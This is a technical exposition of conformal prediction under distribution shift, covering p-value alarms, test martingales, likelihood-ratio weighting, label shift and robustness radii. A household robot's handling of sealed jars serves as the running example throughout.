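If the new scene is exchangeable with the normal ones, the probability that p is at most ε is at most ε. An alarm that sounds when p ≤ 0.05 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. A low value is evidence against exchangeability, but a high value doesn't show that a scene is normal, because a new hazard can have an ordinary score. Whether a low or high value indicates danger depends on the calibration examples. Feldman and colleagues compute p-values from error states, so in their system a high value indicates danger.

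The lowest possible p-value is 1/(N+1), or 5% with 19 normal scenes and about 0.25% with 400. This minimum matters when a robot performs many tests. At ten tasks a day, with one test per task, a 5% limit allows about 180 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year would mean sounding the alarm only when p is at most 1/3,650, which requires at least 3,649 normal calibration scenes.

Another option is to test scenes in batches. Stephen Bates and colleagues showed in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values* (2023) that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for multiple tests, works with conformal p-values even though they share one calibration set. For 100 scenes and a target of 10%, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most k × 0.1/100, and flags the k scenes with the lowest p-values. On average, at most 10% of the flagged scenes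 are normal.

To flag a single scene in this batch, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.1% or less, which requires at least 999 calibration scenes. If ten scenes contain jars and all have extreme scores, a p-value of 1% is enough for each, and 99 calibration scenes can suffice. Batch testing is therefore better at finding common hazards than isolated ones. Because it runs after the robot has acted, it also can't prevent the robot from heating a jar in one of those scenes.

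### Test martingales

A team may also want to know whether the stream of scenes as a whole still matches the calibration data. In 2003, Vovk and colleagues proposed testing this by betting against exchangeability. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each scene, stakes some of it on how the scene's score will rank among the earlier scores. The payoffs are fair if the scenes are exchangeable, so the expected capital stays at 1. Statisticians call the changing capital a test martingale.

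If the scenes are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. A developer can therefore check the capital after every scene and sound an alarm if it reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the robot runs. Feldman and colleagues suggest this type of test for detecting when new human flags no longer match the earlier ones.

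Starting without any data, such a test needs at least four observations to reject exchangeability at the 5% level. Under exchangeability, the n-th score is equally likely to take any of n ranks, so a fair bet can multiply the capital by at most n. The capital is therefore at most 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 after three scenes and 24 after four. After 19 calibration scenes, a single new scene can be enough to reject, but only if the bettor stakes all the capital on one rank and would lose it all on any other.

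Suppose the bettor stakes half the capital on each new score being in the top 5%, and a win returns 20 times the stake. A win multiplies the capital by 10.5, and a loss halves it. If the robot moves to a home where every scene looks strange, the test can reject after two scenes. Practical bets are more cautious and need more data.

A rare hazard takes far longer to detect. Suppose one scene in fifty contains a sealed jar, every scene with a jar scores in the top 5%, and the other scenes are unchanged. The share of scenes with such scores rises only from 5% to 6.9%. The best stake is about 2% of the capital, which grows by an average of about 0.34% per scene. The capital reaches 20 after roughly 880 scenes, or three months at ten tasks a day, and by then the robot has encountered about 18 jars.

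This estimate assumes a calibration set of many thousands of scenes. With only 400, the new scenes soon make up most of the data that later scenes are ranked against, so the jars no longer rank as unusual. The capital would typically level off at around four and never reach 20. A martingale can thus certify that something has changed, but it can also miss a change, and it does not identify the dangerous scene.

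### When novelty detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues examined whether a better method could learn to recognise new hazards from normal data alone. By their definition, a method learns to detect novelty if, given enough normal data, its error approaches the lowest that any detector in a chosen class could achieve. This must hold for every combination of normal and new distributions under consideration.

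They proved that this is impossible in general when normal and new scenes can produce the same input. For example, the text "soup on the counter" may describe an open bowl or a sealed jar. The best detector flags this text if most scenes with it contain new hazards, and lets it pass if few do. The available data are the same in both cases, as with the airtight and vented worlds.

Without such overlap, whether a detector can learn depends on the inputs and the class of detectors. If there are finitely many inputs and the class is flexible enough, a detector can learn by flagging everything it has not seen. Camera images require a further assumption about how far the normal scenes extend. In 2024, Fang and colleagues extended the theory to the performance measures that researchers commonly report.

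These theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible hazard, but a detector can still get excellent results on particular hazards, especially if it builds on a pretrained model.

### Switching to a controller with a physical guarantee

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it is safe. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) combines a novelty alarm with a fallback that does not rely on learned predictions. Its system, SODA-MPC, steers a simulated car past a pedestrian crossing the road.

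Ten small neural networks predict the pedestrian's path, and the car normally plans around their average prediction. The alarm score measures how much the networks disagree. The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 scores from normal pedestrians, which limits false alarms to about 4%.

When the alarm sounds, the car ignores the predictions and assumes only that the pedestrian moves no faster than 4.5 metres per second. The pedestrian must then be within 4.5 metres of the last known position after one second and within 9 metres after two. The car plans a route that stays clear of this growing circle. Anyone below this assumed maximum speed stays inside the circle, however strangely they behave, so the protection does not depend on the calibration data. It fails if a cyclist at 7 metres per second triggers the alarm, or if the car is already too close to avoid the circle.

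To test SODA-MPC, the researchers simulated a pedestrian who walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs straight at the car. The system avoided a collision in all ten of these runs and in ten runs with normal pedestrians. A version that always relied on the neural networks failed to avoid collisions when the pedestrian ran at the car.

The switch still depends on the detector, for which Contreras and colleagues guarantee only the false-alarm rate. In the tests, the alarm sounded at 4.4% of the checks on normal pedestrians and at 91.3% of the checks after the pedestrian started running at the car. All the missed checks were among the first two after the behaviour changed. The detector ran about five checks per second, so the car kept using the wrong prediction for roughly half a second, enough to travel five metres at its initial speed. If a pedestrian behaved strangely but the ten networks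 still agreed, the switch would never be triggered and the speed assumption would offer no protection.

The researchers also applied the alarm to a larger prediction model and recorded traffic. They calibrated it on single moments, again with a limit of about 4%, but counted a pedestrian as abnormal if any moment on the path exceeded the threshold. False alarms rose to 13.9% of normal paths because any of a path's many moments could trigger one, and the alarm still missed 8.3% of the abnormal paths.

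Using the cautious controller all the time would remove the dependence on the detector. Contreras and colleagues also tested this, and the car avoided every collision but never reached its destination. With the alarm controlling when to switch, the car got past normal pedestrians in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the version that always relied on the networks.

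## Reweighting calibration data for a known shift

An alarm reacts to unfamiliar scenes once the robot has met them, but sometimes the developer knows in advance how deployment will differ from calibration. For example, a team that calibrated its planner in student flats may know that its next customers are families, who keep much more food in sealed jars. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for such a shift by giving more weight to the calibration scenarios that will be more common in deployment.

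### How the weights work

The weight of a scene x is the likelihood ratio

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x),

which measures how many times more likely the scene is in deployment than in calibration. The planner then computes a separate threshold for each new scene.

1. Compute the weights of the N calibration scenes and of the new scene.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all N + 1 weights, so that each scene has a share and the shares add up to 1.
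3. Go through the calibration scores from smallest to largest and add up their shares. The score at which the sum first reaches 1 − ε is the threshold.
4. If the sum never reaches 1 − ε, set the threshold to infinity, so that the robot asks for help.

The third step leaves out the new scene's share because nobody knows the score of its correct action. In effect, the method treats that score as infinite. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(N + 1) and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

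The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Imagine that someone has mixed up the N + 1 scenarios and lost track of which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under a shift, the probability that scenario i is the new one is proportional to the probability that Q produced it and P produced all the others:

Q(i) × (product of P(j) over all j except i) = [Q(i)/P(i)] × (product of P(j) over all j).

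The last product is the same for every i, so it cancels, and the probability equals scenario i's share of the total weight. Suppose the pile holds two ordinary scenes, each with a weight of 0.81, and one jar scene with a weight of 20. The probability that the jar scene is the new one is then 20/21.62, or about 93%.

The score S_new is therefore a draw from the N + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities. If we add up the shares, starting from the lowest score, until they reach 1 − ε, S_new has probability at least 1 − ε of being at or below the score where we stop. Moving the new scene's share to infinity doesn't change whether the correct action is in the set, for the same reason as in the unweighted proof.

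The argument needs two conditions. In the formula above, Q(i) and P(i) are the probabilities of a whole scenario, including its correct action y:

Q(x, y)/P(x, y) = [Q(x)/P(x)] × [Q(y given x)/P(y given x)].

The planner can compute the first factor from the scene alone. The second factor is 1 only if the correct action for a given scene is the same in calibration and deployment, which is the covariate shift assumption.

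The second condition is absolute continuity, which means that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. Without it, the ratio divides by zero. P may still produce scenes that never occur in deployment, and these get a weight of zero.

### A test on aircraft noise

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA wind-tunnel measurements of the noise made by airfoils, which are wing-shaped sections. They predicted the noise level from five quantities, such as the frequency and the angle of the airfoil. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model to a random quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration and kept the rest for testing. To create a shift, they resampled the test data with a formula that favoured certain values of two of these quantities. The formula also gave them the true weights.

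| Test data and method | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Weighting restored the average, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. The reason is that a few heavily weighted calibration points largely determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for how many points effectively remain is the effective sample size:

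(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is N when N points have equal weights and 1 when one point has all the weight. To test whether it explained the weighted method's spread of coverage, the researchers ran the ordinary method on unshifted data with only that many calibration points. The two spreads closely matched.

Both conditions held by design in this experiment. The shifted test points came from the same 1,503 measurements as the calibration data, so any of them could have appeared in calibration, and resampling did not change the relationship between the five quantities and the noise.

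### A hazard that becomes more common

Suppose sealed jars appear in 4 of 400 calibration scenarios (1%) and in 20% of deployment scenarios. Each scenario with a jar gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and every other scenario gets a weight of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. The four jar scenarios have a total weight of 80 and the other 396 have 320, so jar scenarios make up a fifth of the calibration weight, which matches their share of deployment scenarios. The effective sample size is 400²/1,859, or about 86.

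We set the error level at 15% and assume a difficult case, in which the model gives the correct action less confidence in every jar scene than in any other scene. Without weights, the threshold is the 341st smallest score, which lies below all four jar scores, so the planner misses the correct action in every jar scene. With weights, the ordinary scenes contribute 320 of a total of about 401 when the new scene has no jar, and 320 of 420 when it does. In both cases, the cumulative weight first reaches 85% of the total at the second-lowest jar score, which becomes the threshold. A new jar scene's score is at or below the second-lowest of four others with probability 2/5.

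The table also shows the result of using a separate threshold for jars. Four examples are too few to set a finite threshold at this error level, so the robot asks about every jar.

| Method | Coverage with a jar | Coverage without a jar | Overall coverage in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 86% | 69% |
| Weighted | 40% | 100% | 88% |
| Separate threshold for jars | 100% | 85% | 88% |

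Weighting brings overall coverage back above 85%, as the theorem guarantees. But the prediction sets still omit the correct action in 60% of jar scenes. The guarantee is an average over Q, so a hazard with a 20% share can have a miss rate of up to 0.15/0.20, or 75%. Weighting also raises the threshold for ordinary scenes, where the robot will ask more needless questions. For a known and recognisable hazard, a separate threshold is safer, and the team can set it without knowing how common the hazard will be.

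The smaller effective sample size also makes a single calibration set less reliable. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the weighted guarantee is an average over calibration sets and does not limit how often a single set leads to too many errors. The standard deviation of long-run coverage is about 1.8 percentage points with 400 equally weighted scenarios and about 3.8 with 86. The jar example gives a similar figure, since coverage on jar scenes has a standard deviation of 20 points across sets with exactly four jars, which changes overall coverage by 4 points.

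The opposite shift reduces the effective sample size much less. If the team stages jar scenes until they make up 20% of the calibration set, and jars will appear in only 1% of deployment scenarios, the weights are 0.05 for jars and about 1.24 for everything else. The effective sample size is about 326. A team can therefore collect extra examples of a known hazard, use them to set a separate threshold, and still correct the overall average. This works only if the staged jar scenes are exchangeable with real ones.

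### A hazard with no examples

Suppose jars appear in only 0.01% of calibration scenarios, none of the 400 contains one, and the share in deployment is again 20%. A jar scene has a weight of 0.20/0.0001 = 2,000. The 400 calibration scenes have a combined weight of about 320, so a new jar scene holds 2,000/2,320, or 86%, of the total. The calibration scenes hold only the other 14%, which is less than the required 85%, so the threshold is infinite and the robot asks for help. In other scenes the threshold is the usual 341st smallest score, so overall coverage is about 88%.

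This result is sound even though the planner has no data on jars. When there are no ties, ordinary conformal prediction exceeds its target coverage by at most 1/(N + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the weighted version has no comparable limit, because a single scene can hold a large share of the weight. Here the excess coverage comes from the planner asking about every jar.

To compute the weights, however, the team had to know from a source other than the calibration set that jars occur in one calibration scenario in ten thousand and in one deployment scenario in five. If the true calibration share were 0.5%, the weight would be 40, and the jar would hold only 11% of the total weight. The planner would then use the 383rd smallest score as its threshold and might heat the jar without asking. A set of 400 scenarios without jars is compatible with both shares, so it can't be used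 to tell which weight is right.

The planner also had to recognise the jar. If the object detector labels both open bowls and sealed jars "soup", the weight depends only on how common that label is. Suppose soup requests are equally common in calibration and deployment, but the share involving a jar rises from 5% to 50%. Every soup scene then has a weight of 1, so reweighting has no effect on these scenes, even though heating the soup directly is now wrong half the time. An unrecorded hazard can break the first condition because the correct action for the same input has changed.

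A team that knows the robot will encounter sealed jars, and has a planner that recognises them, could tell the robot to ask about every one. That rule gives the same protection as the weight of 2,000, and the team doesn't need to know how often jars appear.

If P can't produce a jar, the weight is 0.20/0, which is undefined. The team can still weight the scenes that P does produce. Any common factor in the weights cancels in the shares, so the guarantee holds for the part of deployment that P covers. With jars in 20% of deployment scenarios, guaranteed overall coverage is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. The same formula applies to unsupported hazards without weights.

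### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know the weights, but they can often collect unlabelled scenes from deployment, such as photographs of customers' kitchens. A standard approach is to train a classifier to tell deployment scenes from calibration scenes. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a scene a probability p of coming from deployment, the scene's estimated weight is p/(1 − p).

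With 400 scenes from each source, jars might appear in 80 deployment scenes and 4 calibration scenes. The classifier should give a jar scene an 80/84 probability of coming from deployment, which yields the correct weight of 20. The method doesn't require knowing the correct action in any of the new kitchens.

If none of the 400 calibration scenes contains a jar, the best-fitting probability is 80/80, or 1, and the weight is infinite. The classifier cannot distinguish a P that produces jars once in ten thousand scenes from one that never does. Tibshirani and colleagues had this problem with only five input quantities. In about 2% of cases, one of their two classifiers, a random forest, gave some points a probability of exactly 1, so they limited its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

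Such a limit can remove the protection of a large weight. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a weight of 99. If none of the 4,000 calibration scenes contains a jar, the true weight of 2,000 would give a new jar scene 38% of the total, and the robot would ask for help. With a weight of 99, the jar scene gets only 3%, and the threshold stays finite.

Small errors in the classifier's probability matter most where calibration data are scarce. If the true probability is 0.9995, the weight should be about 2,000. An estimate of 0.99 is off by less than one percentage point but gives a weight of 99, about a twentieth of the true value, while an estimate of 0.9999 gives 9,999, about five times the true value. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a classifier's error can be small while the error in its weights grows without limit in regions where P has very little mass. If a scene from one of these regions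 does appear in the calibration set, its score can dominate the threshold for everything else.

The weights also depend on which features the classifier uses. If every deployment photograph shows a tablecloth that never appeared during calibration, a flexible classifier can separate the two samples perfectly. Every new scene then gets an enormous weight, and the robot always asks for help. A cruder classifier that ignores both tablecloths and lids gives every scene a weight near 1 and corrects nothing. The airfoil results were good partly because the logistic regression classifier assumed exactly the kind of formula that generated the shift.

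A bound by Lei and Candès, which *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021) restates, limits how much coverage wrong weights can cost:

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − ½ × (average of |estimated weight − true weight| over P),

with the estimated weights scaled to average 1 over P. If the team expects jars in 10% of deployment scenes and the true share is 20%, the penalty is 10 percentage points, and an 85% target guarantees 75%. If the team ignores the shift and sets every weight to 1, the penalty is 19 points and the guarantee is 66%, slightly below the 69% in the worked example.

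*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) explains the same result in terms of a target distribution. Estimated weights give valid coverage for the deployment distribution they represent, and the penalty is the total variation distance between that distribution and the real one. In the example, the team's guarantee is valid for a distribution in which 10% of scenes contain a jar.

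Better estimates of the weights can't help with an unsupported hazard, because the weights only make scenes from P more or less common. A scene with zero probability under P still has zero probability whatever finite weight it is given. The average in the bound is also taken over P, so the weights can be perfect on every scene that P produces and still provide no guarantee for the jar.

Several papers from 2026 refine the estimation step. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the weights and raises the coverage target to compensate. For the hazard with a 1% share, a cap of 100 changes nothing because the largest weight is 20. For the hazard with a 0.01% share, the same cap cuts the largest weight from 2,000 to 100, an average reduction of 0.19 over P. The target would have to rise from 85% to at least 104%, so the robot would have to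 ask about every scene, including those without a jar.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) works out how coverage varies between calibration sets when the team estimates the weights, including from the calibration scenes themselves. Its results assume absolute continuity and apply to ratios that follow a formula with a fixed number of parameters. For high-dimensional inputs such as images, *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) avoids estimating the ratio, but still assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same.

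Finding the cause of the shift is simpler than estimating a ratio between images. Tibshirani and colleagues show that if a single known variable drives the shift, the weights depend only on that variable. Suppose 360 of the 400 calibration scenes come from flats and 40 from houses, and the robot will work in equal numbers of each. Each flat scene gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each house scene gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The effective sample size is 144. The team needs only these proportions, provided that kitchens within each type of home follow the same distribution as in the calibration data. If the new houses contain sealed jars and the calibration houses didn't, that assumption fails, and the weight of 5 doesn't correct for the jars.

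### Label shift

Weights can also depend on the correct action. Under label shift, some actions become correct more or less often, but the scenes in which a given action is correct look the same as before. The weight is then Q(y)/P(y), where y is the correct action.

The correct action in a new scene is unknown, so the planner tries each candidate in turn, following a procedure that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. It computes the scene's weight as if that candidate were correct, and includes the candidate if its score is within the resulting threshold. If "take the lid off first" is correct in 1% of calibration scenarios and 20% of deployment scenarios, the scene's weight for that candidate is 20, as in the earlier example.

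The assumption is hard to meet for hazards. For example, all four calibration scenarios that required removing a lid might involve saucepans, while those in deployment involve glass jars. The action is the same but the scenes differ, so the weight of 20 makes the saucepans count more without adding any information about jars. KnowNo's fifth option, "an option not listed here", has the same problem. A new hazard may make that option correct more often, but the model's list would then fail for a different reason than during calibration.

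The absolute continuity condition applies here too, since the weight is undefined for an action that was never correct under P. Angelopoulos and colleagues also state a theorem for general shifts, in which the weight is Q(x, y)/P(x, y), where x is the scene and y is the correct action. They regard covariate shift and label shift as the main cases where a developer can estimate the weights, because the ratio depends only on the scene under covariate shift and only on the correct action under label shift.

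A separate threshold for each correct action is valid under every label shift, so the developer doesn't need the new frequencies.

### Why coverage for each class needs new labels

Separate thresholds for each class, meaning all the scenarios with the same correct answer, stop being valid if the scenes within a class also change. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked whether unlabelled data from deployment could make the thresholds valid again. They assumed the developer knew P completely, including the correct answers, and had unlimited unlabelled scenes from Q.

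They proved that this isn't enough if the shift can be of any kind. For example, a model might give the class "take the lid off first" high confidence for saucepans and low confidence for glass jars. This action could be correct only for saucepans in one deployment and for both objects in another. The photographs from both deployments are identical, but the second requires a much higher threshold. A planner without new labels must behave the same way in both, so if it covers the class in the second deployment, its sets are needlessly large in the first.

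This resembles the earlier argument about the airtight and vented worlds, except that the jar no longer has to be absent from P. The jar may be common in the calibration data, because an unrestricted shift can also change the correct action for a familiar scene.

Han and colleagues showed that coverage can be much lower for some classes than it is on average. They calibrated classifiers on one data source, tested them on another with a 90% coverage target, and recorded coverage for the worst class.

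| Change between calibration and testing | Average coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people performing the same 60 actions | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| Another data set and sensor, 5 actions | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Clip art to real images, 65 classes | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to real images, 345 classes | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% |

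In the third row, average coverage was higher than required, but the classifier missed the correct answer for one class four times out of five. Separate thresholds helped greatly in that case but hardly at all after the sensor changed. In the last row, they increased the average set size from about 5 classes to about 14. A developer could not have predicted which outcome to expect from the calibration data alone.

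The remedy that Han and colleagues propose is an audit, in which people label a sample of deployment scenes from each class. To have any finite threshold, with probability at least 1 − δ that all K classes reach their target, each class needs at least

⌈log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − ε)⌉

labelled examples. For ten kinds of correct action, a 15% error level and 95% confidence, that is 37 examples of each. If one action is correct in only 0.5% of deployment scenes, the team would have to label about 7,400 scenes on average to find 37. A precise threshold takes more, and halving its error takes about four times as many labels.

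*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) also relies on recent labels from deployment, which it uses to train a second model that predicts where the original one will fail. The method guarantees average coverage, and the second model is meant to improve coverage on difficult inputs in practice.

Methods without new labels need a limit on the shift instead. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on labels that the model assigns to the deployment data. Their bound on coverage depends on the model's error on the original data and on how far the inputs in each class have moved. In their image tests, the method recovered some of the lost coverage by producing larger prediction sets. If the model wrongly labeled heating a sealed jar as safe, calibration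 would treat that label as correct, as it would with synthetic scenes that a model labels itself.

### Validity for any data distribution

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can reach its target coverage whenever the calibration data and the new scenario have a joint probability density, whether or not the data are exchangeable. This result seems to contradict the limits above.

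Their proof generalises the step with the mixed-up pile of scenarios. Let f be the joint density of all N + 1 scenarios in a given order. The probability that scenario i is the new one is

(sum of f over all orders with i last) / (sum of f over all orders).

Under exchangeability, every order of the data is equally likely, so each of the N + 1 points has probability 1/(N + 1) of being the test point. Under covariate shift, these probabilities become the likelihood-ratio weights. The weighted method uses these weights in place of the equal shares, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

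The claim is correct, but the developer has to know f, or at least how likely each order is relative to the others. Every distribution has a valid procedure, but the procedure depends on the distribution, and the impossibility results concern a single procedure that must work for all distributions. If the developer puts the wrong f into the formula, the guarantee holds for data that follow that f, but not necessarily for the data the robot encounters.

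Prinster and colleagues name this lack of knowledge as one of two obstacles to using the general formula. The other is computation, because the number of possible orders grows extremely fast as scenarios are added. Nineteen calibration scenarios and one new one can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

The general formula also covers an unsupported hazard, where the likelihood ratio is undefined. If P can't produce a jar, every order that places the jar scene among the calibration data has zero probability. The jar scene must then be the new one, so all the weight goes to an infinite score and the prediction set contains every action. The guarantee therefore holds because the robot asks about every jar, and the planner can apply the formula only if it can identify the current scene as one that P could not have produced.

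The formula is most useful when the shift comes from the system's own choices. In one test, an algorithm repeatedly chose which fluorescent protein to measure next, favouring those with high predicted performance. Each choice moved the data further from the original random sample, but the algorithm had computed the probabilities of its choices, so the researchers knew the part of f they needed. They approximated the sum using only the most recent steps. When they included the last three or four, coverage stayed at or above the target through all ten rounds, while the ordinary method and a version that corrected for only one step fell short. Some of the prediction intervals were infinitely wide. A household robot could correct in the same way for its own decision to spend more time in the kitchen, but not for a family's decisions about what to keep in jars, because it doesn't know the probabilities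 of those decisions.

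## Guarantees for shifts of limited size

A developer who can't say how deployment will differ from calibration can't compute likelihood-ratio weights, but may still have reason to believe the difference is small. For example, a team may calibrate a robot in some of a town's homes and sell it for use in the others. Several methods turn this belief into a guarantee. They all need a limit on the distance between Q and P, and the hazards they allow for depend on how the developer measures that distance.

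### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Once the planner has its threshold, "the prediction set contains the correct action" is such an event. If it has a probability of 85% under P and the distance is 0.05, its probability under Q is at least 80%. In general,

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − ε − d,

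where d is the total variation distance. This argument assumes that the calibration scenarios are independent draws from P and the new scenario is an independent draw from Q.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that assumes nothing about how the scenarios are related. The developer gives each calibration scenario a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. The loss of coverage is then at most

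(sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (1 + sum of wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the full sequence of N + 1 scenarios and that of the same sequence with scenario i and the new one swapped. If the data are exchangeable, the swap does not change the distribution, and the loss is zero. For independent scenarios, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped scenarios, because the swap changes two positions in the sequence. With 400 equally weighted scenarios from P and a distance of 0.05, the loss is at most 9.7 percentage points, compared with 5 by the simpler argument. This bound is looser, but it also applies to data that drift over time or depend on each other.

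In the earlier example, where 2% of deployment scenarios contain an unsupported jar and the rest come from P, the total variation distance is exactly 0.02. With an 85% target, the simple argument guarantees at least 83% coverage and the more general one at least 81%. Both are slightly below the 83.3% from the exact calculation.

Now suppose the user has just put a sealed jar on the counter. The next scenario comes from a distribution of jar scenes that has no overlap with P, so the distance is 1 and the lower bound on coverage is 0.85 − 1, which is below zero. The 83% applies only before anyone knows what the next scenario contains. Barber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new scenario's distribution doesn't resemble the data at all.

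### Distances between scores

The bound also holds if the distances are measured between scores instead of whole scenarios, and the distances between scores can be much smaller. For example, a new tablecloth makes every camera image unlike the calibration images, but if the tablecloth doesn't affect the model's output, the scores keep the same distribution and coverage doesn't change.

The same is true of a new hazard that the model handles well. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse situation, in which a share c of the calibration data comes from a different distribution and the new scenario is ordinary. Coverage falls by at most c times the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two score distributions. This distance is the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the shares of scores below the threshold.

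The calculation also works when the calibration data are clean and some deployment scenarios are unusual. If 2% of deployment scenarios contain jars and the largest gap is 0.3, coverage falls by at most 0.6 percentage points. A capable model can make the gap small, but the team needs labelled jar scenes to measure it. Without them, the team has to use the worst possible value, 1, in the guarantee.

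If the unusual calibration scenarios have higher scores than the ordinary ones, they raise the threshold, and coverage of ordinary scenarios stays at or above the target. In Clarkson and colleagues' synthetic tests, random noise affected 20% of the labels. With a 90% target, coverage of correctly labelled examples was between 95% and 99%, but the prediction sets were larger.

### Fixed weights for older data

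Fixed weights help when a team knows which calibration scenarios to trust most. The planner computes a weighted threshold as it does with likelihood-ratio weights, but the weights don't depend on what a scene contains, and the new scenario always has a weight of 1. If nothing has changed since calibration, these weights don't reduce coverage.

A common choice is to give older scenarios less weight, for example 0.99 for the most recent, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. Suppose the scenarios are independent and each step back in time adds 0.0002 to the total variation distance from the new scenario. With 400 equally weighted scenarios, coverage falls by at most 8 percentage points. With the decaying weights, it falls by at most 4, but the effective sample size drops from 400 to about 190.

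Barber and colleagues tested these weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, predicting how much electricity one state transferred to another. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, coverage was 89.9% and 90.8%, respectively.

For a sudden change, the bound depends on how much data the team has collected since. If a family started keeping its food in sealed jars k scenarios ago and nothing has changed since, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ. That is 37 percentage points after 100 scenarios, 13 after 200 and 5 after 300. For the first scenario after the change, k is 0, so the bound allows coverage to fall to zero.

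### A threshold with a margin

If the developer can limit the total variation distance to at most r, they can offset the possible loss of coverage by calibrating the planner for 1 − ε + r. With a target of 85% and r = 0.05, the developer calibrates for 90%. For 400 calibration scenarios, the threshold becomes the 361st smallest score instead of the 341st. Coverage is then at least 90% under P and at least 85% under any Q within the limit.

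As r approaches ε, the margin requires more calibration scenarios and larger prediction sets. With r = 0.14, the planner has to calibrate for 99%, which requires at least 99 calibration scenarios. With r = 0.15, it has to calibrate for 100%. No finite calibration set can guarantee that with a finite threshold, so the prediction set must contain every action. If r is above 0.15, even a developer who knew P perfectly would have to include every action, because more than 15% of deployment scenarios could be ones where the correct action has the worst possible score.

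The guarantee still applies to average coverage over all scenarios. Suppose the developer sets r = 0.05 and sealed jars then turn up in 5% of deployment scenarios. If the planner covers the correct action in 90% of the other scenarios and in none of those with jars, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The guarantee holds even though the robot mishandles every jar. The stricter threshold makes the robot ask more questions in ordinary scenarios, and the errors it avoids there offset its errors with jars.

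### Which hazards a distance allows

Researchers also use distances other than total variation, and the choice determines whether the guarantee allows for new hazards. A common alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/P) over scenarios from Q. If Q can produce a scenario that P can't, the ratio divides by zero and the divergence is infinite, however rare the scenario is. A guarantee for every Q within a finite Kullback-Leibler radius of P therefore excludes all such scenarios by assumption.

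The table shows both measures for a hazard that makes up 5% of deployment scenarios, when nothing else changes.

| Share of the hazard in calibration | Total variation distance | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| One in a million | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Zero | 0.05 | Infinite |

The two measures also lead to different thresholds. An appendix to *When Environments Shift* gives a formula, adapted from work by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues, for the coverage level that compensates for a given radius. With a large calibration set and a target of 85%, a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.012 and a total variation radius of 0.05 both require calibrating for about 90%. But a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5 requires about 99.8%, which still gives a finite threshold, whereas a total variation radius of 0.15 forces the planner to include every action. A planner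 that tolerates a large Kullback-Leibler radius can look very robust and still have no guarantee against a 1% share of sealed jars.

A finite Kullback-Leibler radius is somewhat less restrictive when it applies to scores rather than scenes, as it does in most of the robotics work. A scene with a jar can lie outside the support of P and still have a score that ordinary scenes sometimes produce, in which case the radius allows it. The radius excludes only scores that never occur under P. For example, it excludes the jar scene if the correct action always gets at least 5% confidence in ordinary scenes but only 1% when there is a jar.

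The Lévy-Prokhorov distance describes a shift with two numbers. The first limits how far every score may move, and the second limits the share of scores that may change by any amount. In a kitchen, the first could represent dimmer lighting that slightly lowers the model's confidence everywhere, and the second could represent new hazards. With limits of 0.03 and 5%, the planner raises the calibration level by about five percentage points and then adds 0.03 to the threshold. If the developer sets the second limit to zero, the guarantee allows only small movements and does not cover a jar whose score is far above anything in the ordinary data.

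### Where the radius comes from

The right radius depends on both P and Q, so calibration data, which come only from P, can't determine it. The same 400 scenarios are compatible with a deployment where nothing has changed and with one where every scene contains a jar. *When Environments Shift* states that the size of the shift can't be known without prior knowledge, and suggests that developers could tune it by experience.

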